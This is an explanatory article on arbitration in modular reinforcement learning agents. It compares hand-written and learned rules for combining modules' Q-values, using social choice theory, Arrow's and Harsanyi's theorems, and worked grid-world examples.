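# Hand-written and learned arbitration rules in agents built from several goal-seeking modules

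## How an agent made of modules chooses one action

Modular reinforcement learning is a way of building a software agent out of several parts, called *modules*, each of which learns to pursue one goal. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward over time. The usual methods assume a single goal and a single stream of rewards, but many tasks involve several goals. Throughout a trip, for example, a driverless car has to keep clear of other vehicles, obey the speed limit, save fuel and try to arrive soon. In a modular agent, a further part called the *arbitrator* turns the modules' preferences into the single action that the agent carries out.

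The arbitrator needs a rule for choosing one action. A designer can write the rule by hand and keep it fixed, or let the agent learn it from experience. Researchers have built agents of both kinds since the 1990s. The choice affects how well an agent copes with change, how thoroughly people can check it, and whether its decisions are fair to the modules and consistent with one another.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

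A *state* is what the agent needs to know about its surroundings to decide what to do. An *action* is something it can do in that state, and a *reward* is the number it receives afterwards. The agent aims for a high total reward over the long run, so once trained it may pass up an immediate gain. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, compares it to someone who has learned to choose salad over cake. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. With a common discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives one step later is worth 0.9 now.

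A *Q-value* is the total discounted reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state and carrying on from there. The standard test case for modular agents shows how Q-values arise. A rabbit lives on a five-by-five grid and can move north, south, east or west. It must find food, which reappears elsewhere as soon as the rabbit eats it, and avoid a wolf. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) adapted this world from earlier work by Sprague and Ballard. In its version, the food module receives 1.0 when the rabbit eats and −0.1 for every step without a meal, while the wolf module receives −1.0 when the wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 for every step without a capture.

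Suppose the food is two moves away. The first move towards it gives a reward of −0.1 and the second gives 1.0, discounted by 0.9, so the food module's Q-value for the first move is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.8 (ignoring everything after the meal). From one square farther out, the Q-value is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. The agent learns these values by starting with arbitrary estimates and correcting each one a little whenever the reward it receives, plus its discounted estimate for the next state, differs from what it predicted.

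### Why split the problem at all

The rabbit, the wolf and the food can each be on any of 25 squares. A single learner that tracks all three positions has 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states. The food module tracks only the rabbit and the food, and the wolf module tracks only the rabbit and the wolf, so each has 25 × 25 = 625 states. With four actions per state, the two modules' tables hold 5,000 Q-values in total, compared with 62,500 in the single learner's table.

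A module that tracks only what its goal requires has fewer combinations of sensor readings to handle, and the reduction grows with the number of things the whole agent must track. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) simulated a house robot that cleans up dirt, puts out fires, watches strangers and returns to a plug to recharge. The robot's sensor readings have about 1.2 million possible combinations, but the recharging module needs only the direction of the plug, which takes ten values.

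However, neither of the rabbit's modules can represent the wolf standing between the rabbit and its food, because neither tracks all three positions. The arbitrator therefore has to weigh food against danger, and it may need the full state to do this well. Simpkins and Isbell calculate the table size for an arbitrator that learns which module to follow. The table has one entry per module for every full state, or 31,250 entries for the rabbit, which is half the size of the single learner's table. Their example therefore keeps some of the saving, but much less than the two figures of 625 suggest. An arbitrator that simply adds up the modules' Q-values doesn't need its own table.

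### Modules side by side and hierarchies in time

The rabbit's modules run in parallel. At every step, each module observes its own part of the state and has a current estimate of the value of every action, but the rabbit has one body and makes one move. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, treat the shared body as central to the problem. They give the example of a person who has overslept and has to dress, collect some belongings and run for the bus without colliding with pedestrians. If every goal had its own body, each module could follow its own policy (its mapping from states to actions) and no arbitration would be needed. Because the goals share a body, the modules share a set of actions, and a move with a high value for one module affects all of them.

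Another tradition, hierarchical reinforcement learning, divides a task into stages that run one after another. Simpkins gives the example of an agent that has to leave a building. A higher level starts a subroutine called "find the door", which strings together many small movements and keeps control until the agent reaches the door. Another subroutine then takes the agent down the hall. This suits tasks whose stages come to an end, but the rabbit has to keep avoiding the wolf the whole time it looks for food.

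Both designs need an arbitrator to choose which of several components controls the body. In the hierarchy, it makes this choice whenever a subroutine starts or stops, while with modules side by side it must choose at every step, because every module proposes an action each time. The same mechanism can work in both designs. Humphrys took a learned switch that Long-Ji Lin had devised mainly for subtasks that combine to solve a larger task, and applied it to the house robot, whose goals compete and interrupt one another.

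Sharing a body also affects what the modules learn. Under the common method of Q-learning, a module updates its estimates as though its own best action would follow at every later step. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as an illusion of control. The food module may put a high value on a step towards the food even though the arbitrator will turn the rabbit round on the next move. Another method, Sarsa, updates each estimate using the action that the agent really takes next, so the module's values come to reflect the arbitrator's choices. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an arbitrator which adds up Q-values reaches the best overall policy if the modules learn by Sarsa, but not if they learn by Q-learning. This result requires reward scales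 that match across modules. With Sarsa, changing the arbitration rule will also, in time, change the values that the modules supply to it.

### Selecting and weighing

The rabbit is at the western edge of the grid, so it has three useful moves. The food is to the north, with the wolf close beside it. Going north is the fastest way to reach the food, but it also brings the rabbit within the wolf's reach soonest. Going south is safest, and going east takes the rabbit around towards the food while keeping some distance from the wolf. The Q-values below are invented for illustration.

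| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Wolf module | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

*Selecting arbitration*, called command arbitration in the papers, gives one module full control of the next action. If the food module gets control, the rabbit goes north; if the wolf module gets control, it goes south. The rabbit never goes east, because east is not the top choice of either module. This is true whether the arbitrator follows the module with the highest single Q-value (here the food module, with 1.0), tosses a coin, or uses a policy trained for a million steps. Simpkins and Isbell, whose own arbitrator selects, list as a limitation that the best action in a state may be one that no module would have chosen.

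*Weighing arbitration* considers every action. The arbitrator multiplies each module's Q-value for an action by that module's weight, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues, lightly simplified,

Q_joint(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + w_N Q_N(s, a),

where *s* is the state, *a* the action, *N* the number of modules and each *w* a weight. With both weights equal to 1, East wins with 1.3. Russell and Zimdars's arbitrator is this equal-weight sum, and they argue that it has advantages over designs in which the modules only recommend actions. The table shows one reason. A recommendation of "north" leaves out the fact that east would have been nearly as good for the food module, and that is exactly what the arbitrator needs to know.

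The rabbit's choice depends on the weights. If the food module has weight *w* and the wolf module has weight 1 − *w*, North scores *w*, East scores 0.6 + 0.1*w*, and South scores 0.8 − 0.8*w*. East scores highest when *w* is between about 0.22 and 0.67. The rabbit goes north above that range and south below it, as if one module had taken control. In this sense, selecting is an extreme case of weighing, with all the weight on one module.

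A selecting rule can still find a compromise when it is the action that some module values most. Humphrys gives a case with two actions, which the first module values at 1.1 and 1 and the second at 0 and 0.9. A rule that follows the highest single value picks the first action, which is worth nothing to the second module. A rule that hands control to the module with the most to lose picks the second action, which both modules value highly, because the second module stands to lose 0.9 and the first only 0.1. Weighing misses some compromises. If East had been worth 0.4 to the food module and 0.3 to the wolf module, no choice of weights would have put it first. At the weights where North and South tie, both score about 0.44 and East only about 0.34.

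Averaging the favourite actions themselves can fail to produce a useful compromise. For the rabbit, north and south would cancel out, leaving it beside a wolf. Gupta and colleagues report that methods of this kind oscillate and settle on inferior policies.

However, a weighing arbitrator needs a value for every action from each module, while a selecting arbitrator can work with one recommended action from each. Adding these values makes sense only if one unit of value means the same in every module. This assumption, called *comparability*, is reasonable when one team has written all the modules. It is doubtful when they come from different authors, and it is hard to reconcile with one of the axioms, or formal conditions, that theorists require of a fair rule.

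### What a designer can write and what training can set

An agent of this kind needs a number or formula in several places, and its designer chooses separately for each whether to write it by hand or have the agent learn it.

The modules' values usually come from training, though older designs often used formulas tuned by hand until the estimates looked fair. Gupta and colleagues also allow for modules trained in advance, whose Q-values stay fixed while the arbitrator learns.

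A *bid* is a number that a module attaches to its recommended action to show how much is at stake for it. A *weight* is a number that the arbitrator attaches to a module. Humphrys describes two ways of dividing the work. In one, the modules send only their preferred actions, and a trained switch chooses among them in each state. In the other, the modules learn what to bid, and the switch only selects the action with the highest bid.

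The *arbitration rule* is the function that takes the state and the modules' preferences and returns an action. A person can write some rules in one line, such as "follow the highest bid" or "take the action with the largest equal-weight sum of preferences." Simpkins and Isbell's Arbi-Q instead learns which module to select, and Gupta and colleagues' GRACIAS learns how much weight to give each module in each state.

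Learning of that sort needs a *global reward*, a separate reward for the agent as a whole. For the rabbit, Simpkins and Isbell set it at 1.0 for finding food, 0.5 for a step that avoids the wolf but finds no food, and 0.0 for meeting the wolf. The global reward does not have to equal the sum of the module rewards or even resemble them. A hand-written rule can run without one, but measuring how well the rabbit is doing requires some such score. Writing a global reward can be difficult. Humphrys accidentally wrote one for his house robot under which the best strategy was to jump in and out of the plug for ever. The reward can also come from data. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* describes inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the rewards people seem to be pursuing from their behaviour. Rothkopf and Ballard instead start with an agent that receives only the global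 reward, and each module must estimate how much of that reward it earned.

"Static" and "learned" describe only the arbitration rule. A *static rule* is one that a designer wrote and that experience does not change. A *learned rule* is one whose parameters were set by training, even if the designer later freezes them. An agent whose modules learn their Q-values and bids still has a static rule if its arbitrator always follows the highest bid. If training adjusts the arbitrator's weights, the rule is learned, even if every module is hand-written.

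A static rule can still respond to circumstances. Humphrys wrote a strict order of priority for the house robot, which attended to people only when there was no fire, and to dirt only when there was neither fire nor anyone about. The program never changed, yet the robot would stop cleaning as soon as it detected smoke. Similarly, the rabbit could have a rule to follow the wolf module when the wolf is within two squares and the food module otherwise. The rabbit's behaviour would then depend on where the wolf is, but the two-square threshold set by the designer would stay fixed.

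## The conditions a good rule should meet, and why no rule meets them all

An arbitration rule does much the same job as a voting system, which turns many people's preferences into one result. Social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies such systems, usually starts with *axioms*, the conditions any reasonable system should meet, and then works out which systems meet them. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, applied this approach to modular agents. They argued that the modules in real problems may well have conflicting goals, and they used social choice theory to show that no rule for such modules can have every desirable property. Their result applies to both static and learned rules because it concerns the function from preferences to actions, regardless of how the agent acquired it.

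### Five axioms

Simpkins and Isbell summarise the argument with five axioms: universality, unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives, scale invariance and non-dictatorship.

*Universality* requires the rule to produce a consistent ranking of the actions, whatever its modules prefer. A programmer who writes an arbitrator for the rabbit can't foresee every module that other people will plug into it. A ranking is consistent if, whenever North ranks above East and East above South, North also ranks above South. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) lists this consistency as a separate axiom, *transitivity*. The rabbit makes only one move at a time, but it needs a ranking to choose another move if a wall blocks its best one. Ranking each pair of actions by majority vote violates universality, because some sets of preferences produce a cycle in which North beats East, East beats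 South and South beats North.

*Unanimity* requires the rule to rank one action above another whenever every module does. A weighted sum can violate this if it allows negative weights. Suppose the food module values East at 0.9 and North at 0.1, and the wolf module values them at 0.8 and 0.1. With weights of 1 and −2, East scores −0.7 and North −0.1, so the rabbit goes north even though both modules value East more. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by keeping every weight between 0 and 1.

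*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the collective ranking of two actions to depend only on how the modules rank those two. If modules report Q-values, only their values for those two actions count. Simpkins and Isbell word the axiom more loosely, as a condition on the modules, whose preference between two actions should not depend on whether a third is available. The standard definition restricts the arbitration rule instead, so a module cannot sway the choice between North and East by misreporting its value for West. This also limits the damage from estimation errors, since a learning module may have a poor estimate for a move that the rabbit has hardly ever tried.

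A sensible-looking rule can break this axiom. A designer who distrusts the modules' scales might rescale each module's Q-values so that its worst action gets 0 and its best gets 1, then add up each action's values across the modules. In this invented example, only the wolf module's value for West changes.

| | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Wolf module, when West is safe | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
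| Total after rescaling | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Wolf module, when West is dangerous | 0.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total after rescaling | 1.67 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The rabbit switches from East to North, although neither module rates either move differently than before. The danger in the west has stretched the wolf module's scale, so the difference between North and East is now small relative to that scale.

*Scale invariance* requires that multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive number does not change the action. A module whose rewards are all ten times larger has the same goal and learns the same behaviour, so its author's choice of units should not give it more influence. Simpkins gives an example where adding up Q-values breaks this axiom. A wolf is to the right of a rabbit, and food is beyond the wolf. The food module's Q-values are 0.8 for a step right and 0.62 for a step left, and the wolf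 module's are −0.4 and 0.95. The totals are 0.4 for right and 1.57 for left, so the rabbit moves left, away from the wolf. (Simpkins prints 0.72 where his formula gives 0.62, but the rabbit makes the same choice either way.) If the food module's rewards are ten times larger, its Q-values become 8.0 and 6.2 and the totals become 7.6 and 7.15, so the rabbit moves right, into the wolf.

*Non-dictatorship* requires that no single module's strict preferences always become the agent's. Such a module is called a dictator, and a rabbit whose wolf module was one would keep away from the wolf and starve. Other modules can still decide between options the dictator ranks equally. The fire-fighting goal of Humphrys's house robot was close to a dictator, but it left the robot free to clean when nothing was burning. The axiom is easy to satisfy. Mishra points out that a rule giving all the power to two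 voters out of many meets it, although most people would still call that rule undemocratic.

### A vote that goes round in a circle

In one of his tasks, Simpkins gives the rabbit a third goal, finding a mate. Suppose that in some state the three modules rank three moves like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | North | East | South |
| Wolf module | East | South | North |
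| Mate module | South | North | East |

The food and mate modules prefer North to East, so North beats East by two votes to one. East beats South by the same margin, with the votes of the food and wolf modules. But South also beats North, with the votes of the wolf and mate modules, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each module's ranking is consistent. Whichever move the rabbit makes, two of its three modules prefer the same alternative.

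The designer could hold a knock-out contest, in which the modules vote between two actions and then between the winner and the remaining action. But the result then depends on the order of the votes. The action left out of the first vote always wins here, so South wins if North meets East first.

Giving the voters unequal weight doesn't always help. In Mishra's example, people rate the outputs of a language model, and groups of 30, 45 and 25 per cent hold rankings with this same pattern. The three majorities, of 55, 75 and 70 per cent, still form a circle.

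### Why no rule satisfies all five

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, every voting rule, not just majority voting, breaks at least one condition of this kind. Arrow's voters submit only rankings, but modules submit Q-values, which also show how strongly they prefer one action to another. Simpkins and Isbell cite a later version, published by Kevin Roberts in 1980, that also covers numerical preferences.

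The extra information does not help. By independence, the choice between any two actions can depend only on the modules' values for those two. If each module's scale is arbitrary, multiplying its values by a positive number and adding a constant must not change the choice. Values of 0.8 and 0.62 can become 1 and 0 in this way, and so can values of 8 and −50. The rule can therefore use only which of the two actions each module prefers.

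The proof depends on the added constant, which Simpkins and Isbell leave out of their version of scale invariance. Without it, choosing the action with the highest product of the modules' Q-values meets all five conditions, as long as no Q-value is negative. Multiplying one module's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. In the earlier example of the rabbit at the grid's edge, this rule picks East, whose product is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, while North and South both score 0.

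However, the product rule depends on the zero point of each module's scale. Adding 0.3 to every reward that the food module receives raises all its Q-values by 3, because they include discounted future rewards, but doesn't change how it ranks the actions. East now scores 3.7 × 0.6 = 2.22 and South 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the rabbit goes south. The rule also fails when values are negative, because the product of two negative values is positive. The rabbit's modules both receive negative rewards, for hunger and for capture.

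Once only rankings matter, the rest of the proof shows that some module must be a dictator. Suppose that the food and wolf modules can force any ranking they agree on, whatever the mate module prefers, and that the three modules have the circular preferences in the table above. The food and wolf modules both prefer East to South, so East ranks above South. If the rule ranks North above South, the food module has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer South. Otherwise, South ranks at least level with North, so East, which ranks above South, also ranks above North. Only the wolf module prefers East to North, so in this case it has prevailed alone.

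A module that can prevail alone on one pair of actions can do so on every pair. Suppose the food module prevails on North over South, and it ranks North first, South second and East third, while the other two modules rank South first. The combined ranking puts North above South because the food module prevails on that pair, and South above East because all three modules rank them that way. It must therefore put North above East. The other two modules could rank North and East in either order, so by independence the food module prevails on that pair however the others rank it. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the food module is a dictator.

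The assumption that two modules can together force a ranking follows from applying the same argument to larger groups first. By unanimity, all the modules together can force any ranking. If that group is split in two, one part can force a ranking without the other, and further splits eventually leave a single module. The argument also holds for an agent with only two modules, provided it has at least three actions.

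### Ways out

The theorem assumes that the agent makes one decision at a time, that the modules can have any preferences, and that the agent has no common scale for comparing those preferences. A designer can change any of these assumptions or accept a dictator.

If the modules' values are comparable, the arbitrator need not be scale-invariant. An arbitrator that adds up Q-values with positive weights meets the other four axioms. Roberts (2005), in *Social choice theory and the informational basis approach*, notes that economists had seen comparisons between people's utilities as a way around Arrow's theorem for over a quarter of a century. Such comparisons are hard to make, but Roberts adds that the information they need can be estimated if it is merely unavailable, not impossible to obtain in principle. The designer of a modular agent is better placed to make such estimates than an economist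 studying a society, because the designer can inspect the modules' reward functions and try out different weights on the whole agent.

Restricting the modules' preferences can also remove the circles. Suppose a driverless car's modules vote on its speed, and each module has a favourite speed and likes other speeds less the farther they lie above or below it. With an odd number of modules, the middle favourite beats every other speed in a majority vote. Its own module and all the modules with faster favourites support it against any slower speed, and its own module and all those with slower favourites support it against any faster one. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. But the restriction is easy to break by accident. Suppose the options are 40, 60 and 70 miles an hour. A safety module prefers them in that order, and a fuel module prefers 60, then 70, then 40. An overtaking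 module prefers 70, then 40, then 60, because it ranks both passing a lorry and dropping back above sitting alongside it. The votes then form a circle, with 40 beating 60, 60 beating 70, and 70 beating 40.

Simpkins and Isbell take up the 2006 paper's suggestion that a special module, a "benevolent dictator", should choose the action, and they train this arbitrator on the global reward. They argue that if the arbitrator counts as a module, the design gives up non-dictatorship and, by Arrow's theorem, keeps the other properties. But Arrow showed that a rule with the other properties has a dictator, not that a rule with a dictator has the other properties. Whether a particular arbitrator has them depends on how it uses the modules' preferences. The arbitrator also may not be a dictator in Arrow's sense, since it has no goal among those the rule is supposed to reconcile.

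Bhat and colleagues propose treating arbitration as scheduling, with the modules sharing time. This avoids the need for comparability and requires the designer to state the trade-offs between goals explicitly. Suppose the food module chooses the rabbit's move on even-numbered steps and the wolf module on odd-numbered ones. On each step, the rule follows one module's ranking, so it satisfies unanimity, independence and scale invariance for any modules. Each step has a dictator, as the theorem requires, but neither module chooses every move in the run.

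The schedule can still produce foolish behaviour. If the food module keeps choosing north and the wolf module keeps choosing south, the rabbit moves back and forth without eating or escaping. Both modules might prefer two steps east to one north and one south, so a rule can satisfy unanimity at every step and still violate it over a longer plan. Strict turn-taking also takes no account of urgency. A better schedule would give the wolf module more time when the wolf is near, but the designer would have to decide how much more by weighing a meal against the risk of capture. The designer can make that trade-off without comparing the modules' Q-values.

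### What follows from a shared scale

Once the modules share a scale, the agent could maximise the sum of their values, or try to raise the lowest one, or satisfy them in strict order of priority. A theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, narrows the choice. It assumes that each module, and the agent as a whole, has consistent preferences over gambles, in the sense that it ranks them by their expected value. It also assumes that when every module is indifferent between two prospects, the agent is indifferent too. The agent's value for any prospect *p* must then have the form

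V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + … + w_N V_N(p),

where *c* is a constant and each *w* is the weight of one module.

A coin toss between two plans shows why the formula is a sum. Each module values the toss at the average of its values for the two plans, and the agent must do the same. Since the agent is indifferent whenever all the modules are, its value depends only on theirs. The function that maps the modules' values to the agent's value must therefore preserve averages, so it has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

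In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) points out that these weights are the same in every state and under every policy. They may be negative, because Harsanyi's condition applies only when all the modules are indifferent. Pitis prefers to allow this, so that a group can go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. Adding the unanimity axiom rules out negative weights.

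The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi argued that the amount of factual information available about the individuals determines whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements. The theorem also doesn't solve the problem of incomparable units. If someone replaces a module with one whose rewards are ten times larger, a designer can restore the old behaviour by dividing its weight by ten, but somebody has to notice the change first.

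Pitis notes that Harsanyi's result also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Modular agents may not meet this assumption. The rabbit's modules observe different parts of the world, so their Q-values may be based on different expectations about what will happen next.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, extend the result to agents that make a sequence of decisions. They consider an agent with several rewards and an objective that ranks its possible policies by how much of each reward they bring in on average. With one discount factor throughout, a single *memoryless* reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can give the same ranking only if the objective amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the rewards, with constant weights. Harsanyi's proof doesn't carry over directly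 because it assumes a finite number of outcomes and considers every possible gamble over them, whereas an agent may face infinitely many courses of events and can produce only the gambles that result from some policy.

Three rules fail this test, except in trivial cases: strict priority among goals, raising the lowest total, and reaching a target for one reward before pursuing another. Suppose an agent can collect one unit of either of two rewards at each step and must raise the lower total. The right choice depends on which reward it has collected less of so far, and a memoryless reward can't depend on that history.

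Skalse and Abate require the single reward to rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. If only the best policy mattered, a memoryless reward could express any task whose best policy always takes the same action in the same state. They set the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to distinguish between imperfect ones. Strict priority can still be a reasonable aim given their result, but a designer who wants it will need something other than a fixed weighted sum of rewards.

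This seems to count against arbitrators such as Gupta and colleagues' GRACIAS, which gives the modules different weights in different states, but Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the modules' values are correct. Weights that vary with the state can correct for errors in those values, such as those caused by the illusion of control. If the values were accurate, varying the weights could lead the agent to make a plan in one state and abandon it in the next.

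### Modules that discount the future differently

Even with accurate values and constant weights, an agent can keep abandoning its plans if its modules discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. The play module receives 0.5 for each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5, so it cares little about tomorrow. The work module receives 0.3 for each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the plans have these values:

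| Plan | Play module | Work module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. The next day, the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

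Pitis proves that no memoryless way of combining the modules can rule this out in general. The combined preferences would have to meet Harsanyi's conditions and also be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that today's preference about tomorrow's action is the same as tomorrow's. If the work module values two plans equally but the play module does not, the agent's preference between them depends only on the play module, so the agent must discount the future at the play module's rate. Likewise, it must use the work module's rate when two plans differ only for the work module. It can't use both rates unless they are equal.

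Constant weights work if the modules have equal discount factors. This is another case where restricting the modules' preferences removes an impossibility. Pitis observes that earlier research on merging rewards or value functions assumed equal discounting without justifying it.

The alternative is to let the weights change with the agent's history. After each step, the agent multiplies each module's weight by that module's discount factor. On the second day, the play module's weight is 0.5 and the work module's is 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while one more day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan and goes to work. After ten days, the work module's weight is about 357 times the play module's. The agent can track the weights by storing one extra number per module, without remembering everything it has done.

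The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern all later ones, which amounts to a dictatorship of one moment. Pitis considers this a strong argument against strict consistency over long periods and proposes a compromise, *historical discounting*, in which the influence of past weights gradually fades. In one example, the agent comes to value occasional play during its first ten steps. With a fading factor of 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. By its first-day preferences, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working for ever.

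Constant weights are therefore safe only if the modules share a discount factor. A team that trains all its own modules can ensure this. A programmer who combines finished modules from different authors may find that their discount factors differ, and matching the reward scales won't fix that. A static rule can handle the problem, because the designer can write the formula for updating the weights in advance. Learning a separate weight for each state, as GRACIAS does, isn't enough by itself. The work-or-play problem has only one state, so an arbitrator that uses only the current state would assign the same weights every day.

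## The case for writing the rule by hand

A designer who writes the arbitration rule by hand knows what it will do with any set of Q-values before the agent runs. If the rule is an equal-weight sum, for example, the agent will never choose one action when every module puts a higher value on another. This follows from the arithmetic, so it also holds for any modules added later. A learned rule may have the same property, but someone has to check the trained parameters for it, and check again after further training.

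Faults are also easier to trace. To check the rule that puts the wolf module in charge when the wolf is within two squares, a tester can place the wolf two squares away, then three, and see whether the module in control changes. If the wolf still catches the rabbit, either the threshold is too small or a module chose a bad move, and the designer can distinguish the two by checking which module was in control.

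A static rule needs no training, so the designer doesn't have to write a global reward for it, and the agent doesn't make poor choices while its arbitrator learns. Kropotov (2020), in *Using Reinforcement Learning and Task Decomposition for Learning to Play Doom*, chose a fixed sum over a learned switch mainly because the switch might need the full state, which would undo much of the saving from splitting up the task. Kropotov thought a learned switch made sense if the modules had an enormous number of actions to sort through, or if most details of the state didn't affect which module to follow. He also granted that rewards are easier to design for a learned switch, because they don't have to add up to a meaningful total.

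Finally, a static rule cannot drift. Bryson argues in *Modularity and Specialized Learning* that adapting a complicated agent is worth the risk only if it is very likely to improve the agent's performance. Keeping the arbitration rule fixed removes that risk from the part of the agent that affects every decision. The agent's behaviour can still change if its modules keep learning, because their Q-values will change, so a designer who wants fixed behaviour has to freeze the modules as well.

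Fixed components also make it easier for the others to learn. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff proved in *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns* (2016) that if all but one of an agent's components follow fixed policies, the remaining component faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If several components keep adjusting to one another, Q-learning may never settle. A learned arbitrator adds one more component that changes while the modules adapt to it. Even when learning settles, how close the agent comes to the best possible policy depends, in their framework, on how the designer has divided up the task.

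### Adding up the Q-values

The best-developed static rule is the equal-weight sum, which Russell and Zimdars published in 2003 under the name Q-decomposition. Kropotov sets out the algorithm step by step. The agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s′*. Every module reports its Q-values for all the actions available there. The arbitrator adds them up and picks the action *a′* with the highest total, apart from an occasional random choice to explore. Each module *j* then corrects its earlier estimate:

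Q_j(s, a) ← Q_j(s, a) + α[r_j + γQ_j(s′, a′) − Q_j(s, a)]

Here r_j is the module's own reward, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction. This is the Sarsa update, named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.

Now suppose that the global reward is the sum of the module rewards. Adding the updates of all the modules together gives

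Q_sum(s, a) ← Q_sum(s, a) + α[r_sum + γQ_sum(s′, a′) − Q_sum(s, a)]

A single Sarsa learner would make the same update if it received the global reward, and it would also choose the action with the highest Q_sum, as the arbitrator does. The modular agent therefore learns and acts exactly as the single learner would, so any guarantee for the single learner also applies to the modular agent.

According to Kropotov, that guarantee applies to learners that keep a separate table entry for every action in every state. They reach the best policy if they keep trying every action in every state, reduce the learning rate at a suitable pace, and gradually stop exploring. The last condition matters because Sarsa learns the value of what the agent actually does, so the values learned by the rabbit's modules reflect its random moves for as long as it makes them.

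### Why Q-learning modules spoil the result

A Q-learning module replaces Q_j(s′, a′) in the update with its own highest value in the next state. The modules' updates then no longer add up to those of a single learner, because each module's highest value may belong to a different action. When that happens, no single action can achieve the sum of those values.

An invented example shows how badly this can turn out. The rabbit can now also sit still, and it has three modules that each want a different piece of food. The pieces lie two squares to the north, east and west. Each module receives a reward of 1 when the rabbit eats its piece and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning gives these values:

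| | North | East | West | South | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module for the northern food | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.810 |
| Module for the eastern food | 0.729 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.810 |
| Module for the western food | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.810 |
| Sum | 2.358 | 2.358 | 2.358 | 2.187 | 2.430 |

Staying put has the highest total, so the rabbit stays put. Each module's value for waiting is only slightly below its value for its best action, because the estimate assumes that the rabbit will walk straight to that module's food on the next step. The totals are the same on the next step, so the rabbit waits again, and it eventually starves with three meals no more than two squares away. The values never improve, because the update doesn't use the rabbit's real next action. This problem is the illusion of control. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic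 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that some researchers call it the *attractor phenomenon*.

If the modules switch to Sarsa, the deadlock breaks. An idle step brings no reward and leads to another idle step, so every module lowers its value for staying. With a learning rate of 0.1, each correction reduces that value by 1 per cent. After three idle steps the total for staying has fallen just below 2.358, and the rabbit moves. It may waver at first, but the same correction gradually lowers the value of every course of action that doesn't end in a meal.

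Summing Q-learning modules doesn't always fail this way. According to *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), splitting up the reward has worked well in practice. Q-learning also has an advantage over Sarsa. In Kropotov's example, a driverless car trained with Q-learning can learn from recordings of human drivers, whereas one trained with Sarsa must learn from its own driving.

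### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof assumes that every module's table distinguishes all the states that matter to the agent's choices. The rabbit's modules don't meet this condition, because the food module doesn't track the wolf, and the wolf's position affects whether the rabbit will carry on towards the food. Suppose that a step north is worth 0.8 to the food module when the way is clear, and 0.2 when the wolf is close and the rabbit will have to turn back. If the wolf is close a quarter of the time, the module learns a single value of 0.65, which is too low when the way is clear and too high when the wolf is close.

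The designer could let both modules track all three positions, but each would then need 62,500 table entries, as many as the single learner, which would remove the saving in size that justified the modules. Russell and Zimdars claim that smaller states are possible only in some cases. Rothkopf and Ballard state that the sum of separately learned Q-values is exactly right when each module's next state and reward depend only on its own state and its own action. Modules that share a body share their actions, so these conditions fail. Rothkopf and Ballard therefore assume that the modules either don't interfere or interfere in ways that the agent can handle approximately.

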